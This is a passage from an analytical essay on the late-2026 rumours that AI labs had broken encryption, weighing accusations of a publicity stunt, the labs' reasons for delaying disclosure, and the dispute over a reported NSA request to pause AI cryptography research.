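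The December warnings also created work for security staff. On 3 December Cloudflare brought forward its deadline for moving entirely to post-quantum cryptography from 2029 to 2027. The move will take far more staff time than answering questions about a rumour, but the company had to make it eventually. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that the cryptographers he talks to were taking the government warnings "deadly seriously" because the timelines for the move had abruptly changed.

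The rumours may have frightened some members of the public into taking odd precautions. People online were telling others to fill water jugs and print their documents, according to Parekh (2026) in *The ‘AI Fear Arbitrage’, and Who Profits from the Panic*.

Sabin worries more about the next warning. In October, flaws in the programming language PHP had set off a similar panic about the internet going down, but they turned out to be much harder to exploit than feared. If managers remember two false alarms, security staff may struggle to get money and attention for a real emergency.

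### Whether it was a publicity stunt

Walsh accuses employees of Anthropic and OpenAI of publishing ominous, vague statements that they know do damage. He compares Anthropic to someone who reports a bomb threat, makes everyone respond and then says there is no bomb. He thinks that investors gain when markets believe the companies have unmatched abilities, and that the companies gain from regulation that suits them.

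Parekh summarises a similar argument that the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made in the New York Times. On the morning of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation of advanced AI while people were still wondering whether the company had broken RSA. OpenAI echoed him, and Anthropic's stock jumped. Anthropic did not publish its paper, which was about quantum computers that don't exist, until that evening.

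This order of events shows that Anthropic could benefit from the confusion, but not that the company planned it. Anthropic had made no official statement about the result before it published, so Walsh is wrong that its "PR machine" warned the world. Several of the best-known hints came from outsiders, including Aaronson, Musk and Hoskinson. Criticism of Steve Weis's unexplained link is fairer, because an Anthropic employee should have expected people to read a lot into it that weekend, and he did not clarify it for eight hours. When Anthropic did make a statement, it said that the results had no practical consequences for today's security, which does not fit the claim that it was running a scare campaign.

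Walsh also wrote a day before the US government announced, on 2 December, that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption that people use, so there was something to worry about. His complaint about vagueness, however, applies even more strongly to that week. Sabin argues that because the companies gave no details, executives and influencers came up with their own alarming interpretations. Prince's posts are the obvious example. Vegter (2026), in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, likewise called the scare overblown and blamed the labs for their handling of it.

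### The case for waiting

Aaronson's question was narrower than Walsh's accusation. Aaronson asked why, if the lattice attack endangered nobody, Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours started.

One answer is that the proof needed outside review, which had not begun when the first rumour appeared. An error like the one in Yilei Chen's 2024 paper could have led organisations to abandon ML-KEM for no reason. The Lean proofs made such an error less likely but did not replace human reviewers.

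Review is a good reason to hold back a paper for two weeks, but a weaker reason to say nothing at all. By the last weekend of November, Anthropic could have announced that it had a theoretical result about lattices that needed a quantum computer and did not concern RSA. Kobeissi and NPR's reviewers told the public most of this on Monday. An earlier announcement would have drawn attention to an unfinished review, but the result was already getting plenty of attention.

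The custom of warning the people affected doesn't justify much delay here either. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first, so that users can install a fix before criminals learn of the flaw. Anthropic followed this custom with HAWK's designers in June. But the lattice attack is useless at real key sizes, so nobody had to install anything before the papers came out. Advance notice let governments and standards bodies prepare answers for worried users, but that benefit probably didn't justify a weekend of rumours about RSA.

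The same custom is a very strong argument for keeping the undisclosed findings secret, because they concern encryption in use, which takes years to replace. Even naming the affected methods could help an attacker decide where to spend computing time. Knowing that an attack exists can make it much easier to find, as Claude's false start on HAWK suggests.

Secrecy also hinders defenders. *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the labs as saying they test their models partly because "finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act", but defenders who don't know which method is weak can't decide which system to fix first. This matters less than it would for an ordinary flaw, because the remedy for any of the older public-key methods is to move to the post-quantum standards, which the labs say are unaffected.

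Silence about the dangerous results may also have made it harder to deny rumours about the harmless one. If a lab has found a weakness in one of five methods and reporters ask about each, truthfully denying four and refusing to comment on the fifth would give the secret away. The lab has to refuse to comment on all five, including the four it could safely deny. Anthropic may have been in this position in November, because *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had been discussing codebreaking with the government since the summer.

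This is an inference, and neither lab has given it as a reason. It also doesn't fully excuse the silence, because Anthropic described the lattice result as harmless on 30 November without discussing anything else, and could have done so two days earlier. But people would have taken a reassurance about one result as a general one, and the company would have looked evasive when the US agencies issued their warning a few days later.

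### Who controls codebreaking research

Vegter worries more that the NSA is trying to control cryptography research. The New York Times reported on 3 December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause such research and to confine any future work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request came weeks earlier, before the rumours that Anthropic had broken a major cipher. If so, the request may have helped to start the rumours, since an employee who heard that codebreaking work had stopped could easily conclude that somebody had broken a code, but nobody has shown that this happened.

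VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says Google was involved to a lesser extent. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, writes that Reuters has confirmed that all three labs stopped. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA disputes reports that it asked them to stop. The evidence for a pause is therefore stronger than the evidence that the government requested it.

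There are good reasons for some official control. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work from the labs, which largely oversee their own security. Nobody can take back a published method, and replacing the encryption it breaks takes years. VandeHei argues that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis, and he calls the arrangement "smart, proactive thinking". He also describes it as something like a "secret regulatory regime", in which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explanation.

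The main objection is that the NSA has a conflict of interest, because a spy agency can gain from a weakness that everyone else would want fixed. An older case shows both the benefit and the harm of secrecy. In 1974 the IBM team that designed DES, the standard cipher of its day, knew of a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against the attack and, at the NSA's request, kept the attack secret. Academics rediscovered it about 16 years later. Until then, DES users were protected without knowing why, while designers of other ciphers kept making ones that the attack could break.

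Governments have tried to do more than ask for secrecy. According to a keynote published by Signal, the maker of the messaging app, the US government once claimed an effective monopoly on encryption, which starved academic research in the field. The cryptographer Bart Preneel dates attempts to stop research and publication to 1975–1998 (Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*). Academics publishing openly during those years developed much of the public-key cryptography that now protects banks.

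Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. According to the Rupture Brief, she also argues that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries. The Brief finds it awkward that the labs' joint statement cites her in defence of testing while the labs keep the results private. Failed attacks can't build trust in a cipher if nobody publishes them. A broad pause could also delay good news, such as Anthropic's three papers supporting unstructured lattices.

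The value of a pause depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discoveries. A pause could give defenders most of the time they need if a foreign lab is five years behind, but only six months if the lab is six months behind. After that, the attacker would know something that honest researchers have stopped looking for. Since two labs made their discoveries separately, the shorter estimate is the safer one to plan for. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, objects to a "permanent monopoly over discovery". A pause that lasted only until the weak methods were replaced would avoid much of that objection, but VandeHei's account of the pause gives no end date.
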